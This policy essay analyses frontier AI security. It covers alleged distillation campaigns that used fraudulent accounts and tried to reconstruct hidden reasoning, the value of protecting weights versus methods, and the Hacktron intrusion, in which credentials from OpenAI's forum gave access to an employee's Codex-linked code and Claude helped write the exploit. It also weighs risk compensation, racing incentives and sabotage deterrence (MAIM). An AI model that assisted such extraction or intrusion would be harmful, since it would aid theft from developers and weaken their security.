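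A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs mainly picks up the teacher's way of working through a problem. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that this gives a developer a cheap start, but that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning. There, a model attempts tasks with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are a poor substitute. The developer also needs varied tasks and reliable ways to check the results, which take a lot of engineering. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, so he has a stake in the practice but also first-hand experience of it.

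Distillation also works only on models that the rival can query, so outsiders can't distill a model that a company reserves for its own staff. A thief with the weights faces none of these limits. They can read the model's exact output probabilities, query it any number of times without losing an account, and continue training from where the developer stopped.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its clients' requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic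 released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further that September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

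China rejected the accusation. According to CNN, its embassy in Washington called the American focus on distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. Neither addressed the particular accounts or models in the remarks CNN quoted.

There is fairly good evidence that large campaigns took place. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers and matched MiniMax's activity to the company's public product plans. The agencies' account of what the campaigns achieved is weaker. They infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is central. Some of their dates are also hard to reconcile. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.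 They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

They also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only weeks before Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, thinks that was too little time for Fable 5 to have had any effect. He sees distillation becoming less important as developers spend more effort on reinforcement learning.

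### Is distillation a kind of model theft?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies whose distillation "cross[es] the line into IP theft". Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, replies that distillation as such is not model theft, because the distiller never enters the developer's systems or copies the weights. Copyright doesn't protect text that an AI system wrote without enough human authorship, and patents aren't suited to protecting it either. Ordinary answers aren't trade secrets, because anyone with an account can get them.

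The law is more likely to apply to how distillers obtain access. Distillers who use false identities to return after a company closes their accounts might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Sokhansanj therefore favors helping companies detect fraudulent accounts and share information about them, without making a model's answers property.

His argument about trade secrets would be weaker if distillers obtained full reasoning that the developer meant to hide. He wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. But Anthropic had already described attempts to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning, and the agencies later listed extracting reasoning among the companies' tactics. Lambert thinks the practice is essential because answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on.

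Distillation and weight theft call for different defences. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. That is roughly 16 gigabytes of text, less than 1 percent of the size of a two-terabyte weights file, and it leaves through the normal customer connection. An upload limit that would delay weight theft for months would therefore not slow distillation at all.

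### How much capability gets through?

Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two companies, yet makes some of China's strongest models. This suggests that the amount of distillation doesn't determine how good a model is. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have yielded just over 1 billion tokens, well short of the 4 billion that can distil R1. But Anthropic counted only exchanges with Claude, and only from the accounts it found, and the agencies name 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled.

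Epoch AI reports on experiments that measure the effect more directly, in which developers distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table gives the models' scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
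|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept 91 percent of R1's score on AIME, while the smallest kept 36 percent. On GPQA, the smallest scored only slightly above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. R1 shows its reasoning in full, so a rival that distils a model with hidden reasoning should expect to keep less of the original's performance.

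Training on another model's outputs transfers easy skills much better than difficult ones. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model on worked solutions from recent American models. Its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On the harder MATH benchmark, it reached only 12 to 16 percent, compared with 11 percent for a version trained on questions and final answers alone.

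*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) gives a possible reason. In its experiments, distillation made student models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve, but added much less to the range of problems they could solve. In all 27 comparisons, the distilled student solved a smaller share of problems in one attempt than it had been able to solve at least once in many attempts before distillation. If this pattern holds for large models, a rival needs a strong model of its own before it can gain much from distilling a better one. The students in both experiments were tiny by commercial standards, though, and Chinese developers train far larger models.

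A distilled model can also look better than it is. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns against assuming that a distilled model which matches its teacher's main test score has kept the ability behind it. For example, people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only 56 percent of the time, but OpenAI's mini models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Some Chinese models may therefore be further behind in general use than the measured gap of four to eight months implies.

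Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though it doubts the saving reaches tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation would make up for only part of that difference.

If distillation contributes less than the US agencies claim, however, more of Chinese developers' speed comes from their own work, and stopping distillation would extend the American lead by less. Beren notes that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model with no borrowed examples, although the process was less efficient. He adds that China has plenty of experts who could write training data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that stopping distillation would cause only a temporary setback, which would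 hurt independent developers more than large technology companies.

American companies can reduce what leaks. The agencies recommend limiting how much reasoning suspicious customers see and quietly sending them to weaker models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learned less from summaries of another model's reasoning than from the full text, but still a useful amount. Adding random noise to answers also makes copying harder, though it makes the answers somewhat worse for honest customers.

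### Why methods are harder to hold than a file

An engineer can pass on an algorithmic secret in a sentence or two, as Brundage observes. Nobody can do that with weights. Writing out a trillion of them by hand at one per second would take about 32,000 years. (Brundage's own figure, hundreds of thousands of years, would fit a model about ten times larger.)

Rivals can sometimes work out a method without any leak, because once they know something is possible, they have a better idea of where to look. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though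 its figure for o1 is speculative.

Methods leak slowly and incompletely. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy American methods. Ideas also flow to American companies, which read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open models.

### The Hacktron intrusion

In July 2026, outsiders gained access to some of OpenAI's methods without knowing anyone who worked there. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how researchers at a small security company broke into the server that hosted OpenAI's community forum and found that login credentials stored there also worked for ChatGPT. One set belonged to an employee who had linked Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to the company's private code. To prove they had access, the researchers told Codex to propose a harmless change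 to a document in that code, and then stopped. They reached the code less than 72 hours after discovering the first flaw.

Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, cites people familiar with OpenAI's systems who said the repository holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets but is not thought to include the weights. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about the repository and of code changes. Hacktron reported the flaws through OpenAI's reward programme for security researchers, and OpenAI paid $6,500. But OpenAI says the programme explicitly excluded tests of the forum, so the company had authorised only part of what the researchers did.

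The route the researchers used shows why code is so exposed. Programmers need to read and change it all day, and they connect it to tools for doing so. Nobody needs to connect a weights file to a programming assistant. But the intrusion doesn't show that the weights were safe, because the researchers never tried to reach them, and a foreign intelligence service would not have stopped there.

AI is also making such intrusions cheaper. Claude Opus 4.8 failed over several sessions to write a reliable attack on the forum's software, but Opus 5 succeeded within hours of its release. The researchers were experts, and they spent less than $3,000 on Claude over a two-month project that also included other companies. The same tools should help attackers who want weights, so AI makes both code and weights harder to protect, though code starts out with many more ways in.

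### Brundage's case for putting weights first

Brundage accepts that companies will fail to protect most of their methods. He would concentrate on the weights, which are easier to guard, and argues that some weights will always be worth protecting because they cost billions of dollars to train or perform very sensitive tasks. Methods are valuable only to someone with the chips to run them, and governments can control chips more easily than ideas.

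He wants data centres to treat weights like valuables in a vault. Only approved kinds of data could pass through the cables, several people would have to agree to any transfer of the weights, and guards would watch anyone who came near the chips. He compares the weights to the private keys that secure the internet. Billions of people depend on those keys, and some would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

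Comparing weights to a key is too optimistic in one respect, because a key is a tiny file that can stay inside one special device, while a popular model's weights have to sit in the memory of thousands of chips in several data centres. Brundage proposes protecting the weights with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip works on it, but he concedes that the available versions don't yet work for models of commercial size.

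He also responds to the point about distillation, arguing that even if DeepSeek partly distilled R1 from o1, R1 was still worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expects that distillation sometimes won't be enough, perhaps because the underlying model matters a great deal, and that a rival will then still want the weights. The experiments with small student models support this. His example is from early 2025, though, and a rival's model that is always slightly worse may still be good enough for many dangerous purposes.

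### Two rivals with the same methods

The value of guarding the weights depends on what else a rival lacks. Suppose an American company trains a new model in three months, and two rivals know all its methods on the day it finishes. One has as many chips as the company, and the other has a tenth as many. If training time depends only on the number of chips, the first rival needs three months and the second needs 30. If the rivals can also distil the model and so need only a quarter of the computing power, the times fall to about three weeks and seven and a half months. The table applies the earlier formula for the expected lead, with all figures in months.

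| Rival | Catch-up time | Lead if theft takes 3 months | Lead if theft takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chips, can distil | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Equal chips, can't distil | 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| A tenth of the chips, can distil | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| A tenth of the chips, can't distil | 30 | 2.7 | 8.6 |

Better security adds three days against the rival with equal chips if the model is public and less than a month if it isn't, so the objection is largely right in that case. Against the rival with few chips, the same security adds two and a half months for a public model and almost six for a private one, even though that rival knows every method. The weights contain the results of computation that it can't easily repeat, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training one. The 30-month figure is probably too high, because a rival short of chips would train a smaller model or find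 its own ways to use less computation.

Brundage aims to make stealing weights much more expensive than recreating them. This is easier when a rival has both the methods and the chips, because it can recreate the model for the price of a training run. He thought such runs would soon cost more than Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment that reportedly cost about a billion dollars. A rival that can't get the chips can't recreate the model, so theft remains attractive to it even at a very high price.

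A rival with plenty of chips but outdated methods may gain more from the leader's secret methods than from its weights. A stolen model falls behind as soon as the leader trains a better one, whereas a method that halves the computing power needed for training also helps with every later model. A company facing such a rival has good reason to protect its methods too, at least the few it can confine to a small team. Brundage himself thinks some methods are worth protecting for a while.

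## Does partial security make labs and governments complacent, or keener to race?

Partial security may encourage AI companies to take more risk, but in most studies of other protective measures, the extra risk doesn't cancel the benefit. Security also makes it more rewarding to build a powerful model first. That could intensify the race, although companies are already racing even though their security is weak.

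### Three separate worries

People may misjudge how safe they are. They may also take more risks because they feel safer, which researchers call risk compensation. And secure ownership of the weights may make racing more rewarding, even for those who judge the dangers correctly.

Suppose better security cuts the chance that a state steals a company's main model this year from 50 percent to 20 percent. If nothing else changes, the expected harm falls by 60 percent. But a company that feels safer might build a model whose theft would do two and a half times as much damage, which brings the expected harm back to its original level. If the company wrongly believes that the chance of theft is only 10 percent, it might accept five times the damage. The table gives the expected harm as a share of the original.

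| Company's response | It correctly puts the chance at 20% | It wrongly puts the chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the same model as before | 40% | 40% |
| Goes halfway to the damage it could accept | 70% | 120% |
| Goes all the way | 100% | 200% |

In this example, a company that judges its protection accurately can at worst use up the whole benefit of its security. It ends up worse off than it would be without that security only if it overestimates its protection.

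The bottom row assumes that people adjust their behaviour until they feel exactly as much risk as before. The psychologist Gerald Wilde called this risk homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a COVID-19 study, distinguishes this from risk compensation, which requires only that protection leads to some riskier behaviour. People in the study stood closer to someone in a mask, but the compensation was "at best partial".

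### What drivers do when cars become safer

The economist Sam Peltzman made risk compensation famous in 1975. In the 1960s, the US government began requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels in new cars, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman compared deaths over time and concluded that the rules had not reduced them. His figures implied that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and nonfatal accidents increased, which would fit protected drivers taking more risks.

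Robertson (1977) soon disputed this in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some riskier driving, but the devices' direct benefits appeared to far outweigh it. A later article on HIV prevention, *Give PrEP a chance*, calls Peltzman's results "proven to be erroneous". That criticism applies better to his claim of a complete offset than to the idea that drivers compensate at all.

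Studies of one country over time have trouble separating the effect of a safety rule from everything else that changed in the same years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, could compare American states because the states adopted seat-belt laws at different times between 1984 and 1997. They looked separately at deaths among people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A driver's belt doesn't protect these people, so if belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. They found that belt use clearly reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among anyone else.

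Cohen and Einav also explain why some earlier studies linked seat belt use to more deaths. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts save lives. When Cohen and Einav corrected for this by using seat belt laws to predict belt use, the apparent harm disappeared.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and added data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9 percent, and the main estimates again showed no increase in deaths outside cars. A few alternative estimates did show an increase. In most versions that gave populous states more weight, for example, deaths outside cars rose after states moved from weak enforcement to strong. Seat belts may therefore cause a little compensation, but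 not enough to cancel their benefit.

Anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, had a less encouraging result. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes. From 1981 to 1983, drivers with anti-lock brakes had rather more accidents than the others over the same mileage in similar conditions. The researchers, who also collected data on driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986, identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do.

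Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of drivers who chose their own cars, but the study covers only one occupation in one city. The result may also reflect how brakes differ from seat belts, since a driver can use better brakes to go faster or follow more closely, while a belt helps only in a crash.

Competition may also increase risk compensation. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One, where drivers can win races by using extra safety to go faster. Its estimates suggest that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

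Drivers also respond to changed incentives when their cars stay the same. Road deaths rose by about 10 percent after some American states limited drivers' liability for accidents, according to NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). These drivers had less to lose from a crash, whether or not they felt safer. The claim that security makes racing more worthwhile is about incentives of this kind, so research on whether people feel safe can't settle it.

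### What researchers have tested in information security

There is much less evidence about computer security. Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, reviewed the research and concluded that nobody had produced compelling evidence for risk homeostasis in either safety or security. They could not design an experiment that was both realistic and ethical, because participants would have to risk losing their own data.

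The closest study in the review is a survey of 176 people by Zhang and colleagues. Respondents who thought technology protected them well were less inclined to follow their organisation's security rules. This looks like risk compensation, but the survey measured intentions, not behaviour. The results also suggest that a feeling of control, rather than a wish to keep risk constant, may explain the difference.

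Another study in the review found that people were more willing to pay by credit card online because they could count on their bank to reverse any fraud. Taking this extra risk was reasonable, since the bank would bear most of the loss and they could shop more easily.

More recent work has not closed the gap. Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, tests a revised version of the theory and argues that new security products can make security worse. But antivirus software mostly protects one person's computer, and the owner can't easily tell how well the software works. *Risk homeostasis and security fatigue* (2023) is a case study of specialists who handle sensitive data at work, which is closer to an AI company's situation. But a case study can't show how common an effect is, and these employees don't decide what their organisation builds.

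### Would an AI company behave like a driver?

Renaud and Warkentin apply four conditions from the road-safety researcher James Hedlund. People are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. An office worker with antivirus software may meet few of these conditions, because the software runs in the background and company rules limit what the worker may do.

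AI company executives seem to meet all four of Hedlund's conditions. They receive reports on security, a theft would hurt their business, competitors give them a reason to move faster, and they largely decide which models to train. By those conditions, executives are more likely than staff to compensate. The Formula One study supports the same conclusion, because AI companies also compete on speed.

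But a company makes its largest decisions over months and can write rules for them in advance. Anthropic's scaling policy, for example, requires stronger protection once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic announced such protection in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), together with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Deliberately pairing more security with a more dangerous model could be called planned risk compensation. Whether it is reckless depends on how well the company estimates what the security achieves.

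A large organisation can also get that estimate wrong even when some of its staff know better. Security engineers may understand every gap in the defences, while the executives who approve a release hear only that the company has met its standard. No study has measured how often this happens at AI companies, so the research on drivers supports a warning but no numerical estimate.

### What does it mean to meet a security standard?

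Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) illustrates the problem. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the revision minor, and just over a week later it announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place.

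Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements just before it had to meet them. The exemption covers employees who can request access to systems that process model weights, and the number of such employees isn't publicly known. It may also weaken protection against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an exempt employee's account can do much of what the employee can.

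In a later dispute over whether the exemption also covers staff at data-centre providers, one critic estimated that a broad reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers of the policy had assumed. If 0.5 percent of exempt staff secretly worked for a foreign state, the share Dean assumed for AI 2027, a group of 75 would have a 31 percent chance of containing at least one agent, while a group of 2,500 would contain about a dozen. These figures are rough, and Dean's share may not fit data-centre workers, but they indicate that the reading of a footnote can greatly change the risk from insiders.

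The name adds to the risk of confusion, because ASL-3 sounds like RAND's SL3 but is a different standard. RAND designed its SL3 controls to counter 31 highly feasible types of attack from organised crime and insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, as the December 2026 press reports suggest Anthropic did. A minister who heard that a company had reached "level 3" would have to ask which standard was meant and which attackers it covered.

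When RAND (2024) published its security levels, it wrote that nobody should see them as requirements or "part of a compliance regime". A company that treats them as a checklist may choose controls that are easy to certify over ones that would stop a particular attacker.

The companies' public statements are the best evidence against simple complacency. Anthropic's standard lists the attackers it excludes, and the company admits in its August 2026 risk report that it can't stop top-tier states. Its latest scaling policy also includes RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible", according to Blockchain News. A policy that states its limits misleads careful readers less than a vague one does. In mid-2025, OpenAI's policy did not specify which attackers its "High" security standard should stop.

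These admissions show that the companies know about the danger, yet they have kept building more capable models. Even a company that judges its own security accurately may carry on because it fears falling behind, and clearer standards would do little to reduce that fear.

Government complacency is harder to assess. Gupta reports that Rosen has called for the government to share classified threat assessments, which suggests that the companies may underestimate attackers because they lack information the government already has. The homeland security secretary's mistaken assurance about the FEMA breach suggests that officials can be overconfident too, but that is one case, and it concerns the government's own network. Nobody has published a study of how officials interpret AI companies' security levels.

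### Jordan's argument that security rewards racing

In *Hot Take: Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan argues that security could do harm even if nobody misjudges anything. He first imagines a world in which anyone can easily steal any model. Training a model there would bring no profit or military advantage, because everyone else would get it too. Only a well-funded group that wanted everybody to have artificial general intelligence would pay to build it.

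He then imagines a world in which theft is impossible. Whoever builds such a system first could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries have a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world lies somewhere in between, and each improvement in security makes racing a little more attractive by reducing the number of actors who can steal the product.

The competing-routes formula supports part of this. If theft takes 12 months on average instead of 3, the expected lead over the slow rival triples, from 2.7 months to 8. Anything a developer can gain only while no one else has the model also triples. A careful developer could spend those months on safety, but they also make winning more valuable to a careless one.

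Jordan also points out a problem with his own argument. He thinks several governments, and possibly some competitors and criminals, could steal the leading models under current security. By his argument, investors should expect to lose their advantage at once and refuse to invest. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence. He finds it equally puzzling that anyone invests in models whose weights the developer gives away.

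### Why do investors pay for models that can be stolen?

A company can earn a lot from a model before a theft, and may keep earning afterwards. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $200 million a month for a year, until a better one replaces it. The table gives expected revenue, assuming theft happens at a constant rate.

| Share of later revenue lost after a theft | Mean theft time of 3 months | Mean theft time of 12 months |
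|---|---|---|
| All of it | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Half | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| A tenth | $2.2 billion | $2.3 billion |

If theft ends all revenue, better security turns a loss into a profit, which fits Jordan's argument. If theft removes only a tenth of later revenue, the model is profitable with or without better security, and the improvement raises revenue by just 4 percent.

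For theft by a foreign state, the bottom row is probably closer to the truth. Customers pay for a reliable service, and a thief would need many chips to offer one. A state that wanted to keep the theft secret could hardly sell the model openly, and many American businesses would avoid a product they knew was stolen. A lack of chips would be less of an obstacle for another large AI company, but such a company would risk lawsuits and losing its customers.

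Open-weight models also count against the strong form of the argument. Several Chinese companies release their weights to everyone and still spend heavily on the next model, so exclusive ownership can't be the only reason to invest. These companies may want customers for related services, a reputation that attracts talent, or government support. But some of them now seem to be keeping their best models private, which suggests that exclusivity matters more as models become more valuable.

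Two other explanations would leave Jordan's argument largely intact. Investors may expect security to improve before the most valuable models exist, and so already be responding to the future reward. Or they may not think much about theft, because nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model. If so, a confirmed theft could deter them from investing, and better security would then bring them back.

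The argument fits governments better than companies. A government that pays for a model to gain a military advantage loses much of that advantage when its main rival steals a copy, and it has no revenue from customers to offset the loss. It could instead save its money and steal someone else's model. Reliable security would make that option less attractive and so encourage governments to build their own models.

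### Thieves and leaders who could slow down

Jordan acknowledges leaving out misuse, and says the case for more security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about it. Criminals or hostile states could use a stolen model to attack computers or develop weapons. He adds that companies might decline to create dangerous abilities if thieves were obviously going to misuse them. So far, though, weak security has not produced the restraint that was supposed to make up for the risk of theft. Companies have built models with strong hacking skills while admitting that top-tier states could steal them.

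Another reply is that a leader has less reason to rush if its weights are secure than if it expects them to be stolen immediately. Suppose a new model has a 70 percent chance of working safely if its developer uses it at once, and a 95 percent chance after two more months of testing. The developer wants to avoid an accident and stay ahead of its rival. With constant rates, the chance that the rival still lacks the model after two months is e^(−2/*L*), where *L* is the expected lead in months. The table gives the chance that a developer who waits achieves both aims.

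| Rival's catch-up time | Mean theft time of 3 months | Mean theft time of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% | 58% |
| 24 months | 45% | 74% |

With weak security, the developer does better to use the model at once and take its 70 percent chance. With stronger security, waiting is better against the slow rival but not against the fast one. The size of the prize doesn't affect which choice is better, since it multiplies the value of both equally.

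The prize still affects how many others join the race and how much they spend. If extra spending halved the slow rival's catch-up time to 12 months, the developer's chance after waiting would drop from 74 to 68 percent, and hurrying would again be the better choice. Jordan's effect could therefore undo the benefit, but only if better security led to a very large increase in rival investment.

The example also assumes that the developer worries about only one rival. Better security gives a leader more room to be careful, but even a company with perfectly secure weights may still rush because another American company is weeks behind with its own model. Companies could agree to slow down together, but none can easily prove how good its security is, so each may suspect the others of cutting corners.

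### What evidence would settle the matter?

The claim that companies or officials misjudge how secure the companies are is the easiest of these to test. Before each simulated state attack on a company, its executives and the officials who oversee it could separately record how likely they think the attack is to succeed. If the attacks succeeded much more often than one group predicted, that group would be overconfident. Daily Sabah reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to get access to developers' internal systems so they can assess models' capabilities and safety measures. Evaluators with that access could also help run such a test.

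Risk compensation is harder to detect, for the reason Cohen and Einav found with seat belts. Companies tighten security when they expect to build more dangerous models, so security and danger will rise together even if better security doesn't lead anyone to take more risks. A better test would use a legal requirement that applied to some companies earlier than others, just as seat-belt laws took effect at different times in different states. Researchers could then check whether companies under the rule trained riskier models sooner than they had planned. There are only a handful of leading companies, so researchers might have to rely on internal documents rather than statistics.

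If Jordan is right, investment would fall if investors learned that a state had stolen a leading model, and recover as security improved. If a confirmed theft hardly affected spending, exclusive ownership would matter less than he supposes. The early leaks of models from Meta and Mistral are only a weak test. Both companies kept building models, but Meta had already shared its weights with outside researchers, and neither model was valuable enough to change the balance between states.

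## Would a rival that cannot steal turn to sabotage or attack?

Blocking theft gives a rival more reason to sabotage an AI project. But the rival would also have to expect a lasting disadvantage, think the attack would work and accept the risk of retaliation. Companies can reduce the danger by protecting their models against sabotage as well as theft. However, a desperate state may start to consider missile strikes if hacking no longer works for either purpose.

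The argument has four steps:

1. A state fears that a rival's AI will leave it permanently weaker, for instance because the rival will be able to invent weapons it can't match.
2. Stealing the model is a cheap way to keep pace, and much less dangerous than fighting.
3. Better security takes that option away.
4. The state must then match the model by its own research, strike a bargain, or stop the rival by sabotage or force. If it can't catch up in time and doesn't trust the rival to keep a bargain, it is left with sabotage or force.

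Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) come close to this argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing those rivals' best models.

The first step conflicts with the earlier objection that rivals soon catch up. A state that expects to match a model within five months has little reason to risk a war over it. Both objections can hold only if they concern different rivals, or if a five-month lead would be enough to gain a lasting advantage.

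### Why would states fight instead of making a deal?

War is destructive, so two states should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds two convincing reasons why they sometimes fail. The first is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and have an incentive to bluff. The second, which Fearon calls a commitment problem, is that they may be unable to make a credible promise to keep a deal, because no higher authority can enforce it.

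Preventive war is one of his examples. A rising state has good reason to offer concessions while it is weak, because it doesn't want to be attacked. But once it is strong, it can demand more, and the declining state will have to give in. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize in every period. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. The discount factor is *δ*, and *c* is what a war would cost the declining state, in units where the whole prize for one period is worth 1. The declining state should attack if:

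*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

Suppose that *δ* is 0.9, so the prize is worth 10 over all future periods, and that the rising state's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 percent. The declining state should attack unless war would cost it more than 4, or 40 percent of the prize. The formula alone would allow higher costs, but the limit is 4 because the rising state can't demand more than the whole prize. If the chance would rise only to 55 percent, attacking would never be worthwhile.

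In this example, a chance of theft makes war less attractive to the declining state, although attacking can still be worthwhile. If the state has a 60 percent chance of stealing the source of its rival's new strength and so keeping the odds even, it should attack only if its losses from war would be less than 28 percent of the prize's value.

Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed others to make matching gains. A state that led in AI and prevented the theft of its weights could offer its rival access to some models, or a share of the wealth they produce. The rival would still have to believe that the offer would last.

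*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Its author thinks the only country with such a system would be more likely than not to gain a decisive advantage over all others. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier promises. Powell (2006) finds that a large, rapid shift in power underlies each of Fearon's commitment problems, and AI could produce a faster shift than any army.

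Fearon's own historical example suggests some caution. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military strength. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, and thinks it made German leaders more willing to run a risk that also had other causes.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

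Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage would keep states from racing to build superintelligence. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting it gain sole control of the technology, and that if every state knows this, none will make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

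The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

A state threatening sabotage might begin by spying on a project and secretly interfering with its training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes physical attacks as the strategy's last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also includes among the forms of sabotage corrupting a model during development and destroying the supply chains for AI chips.

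Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat of sabotage to especially dangerous activities, above all a project in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. They want rivals to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack and to accept inspections of data centres. The original strategy also proposes building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

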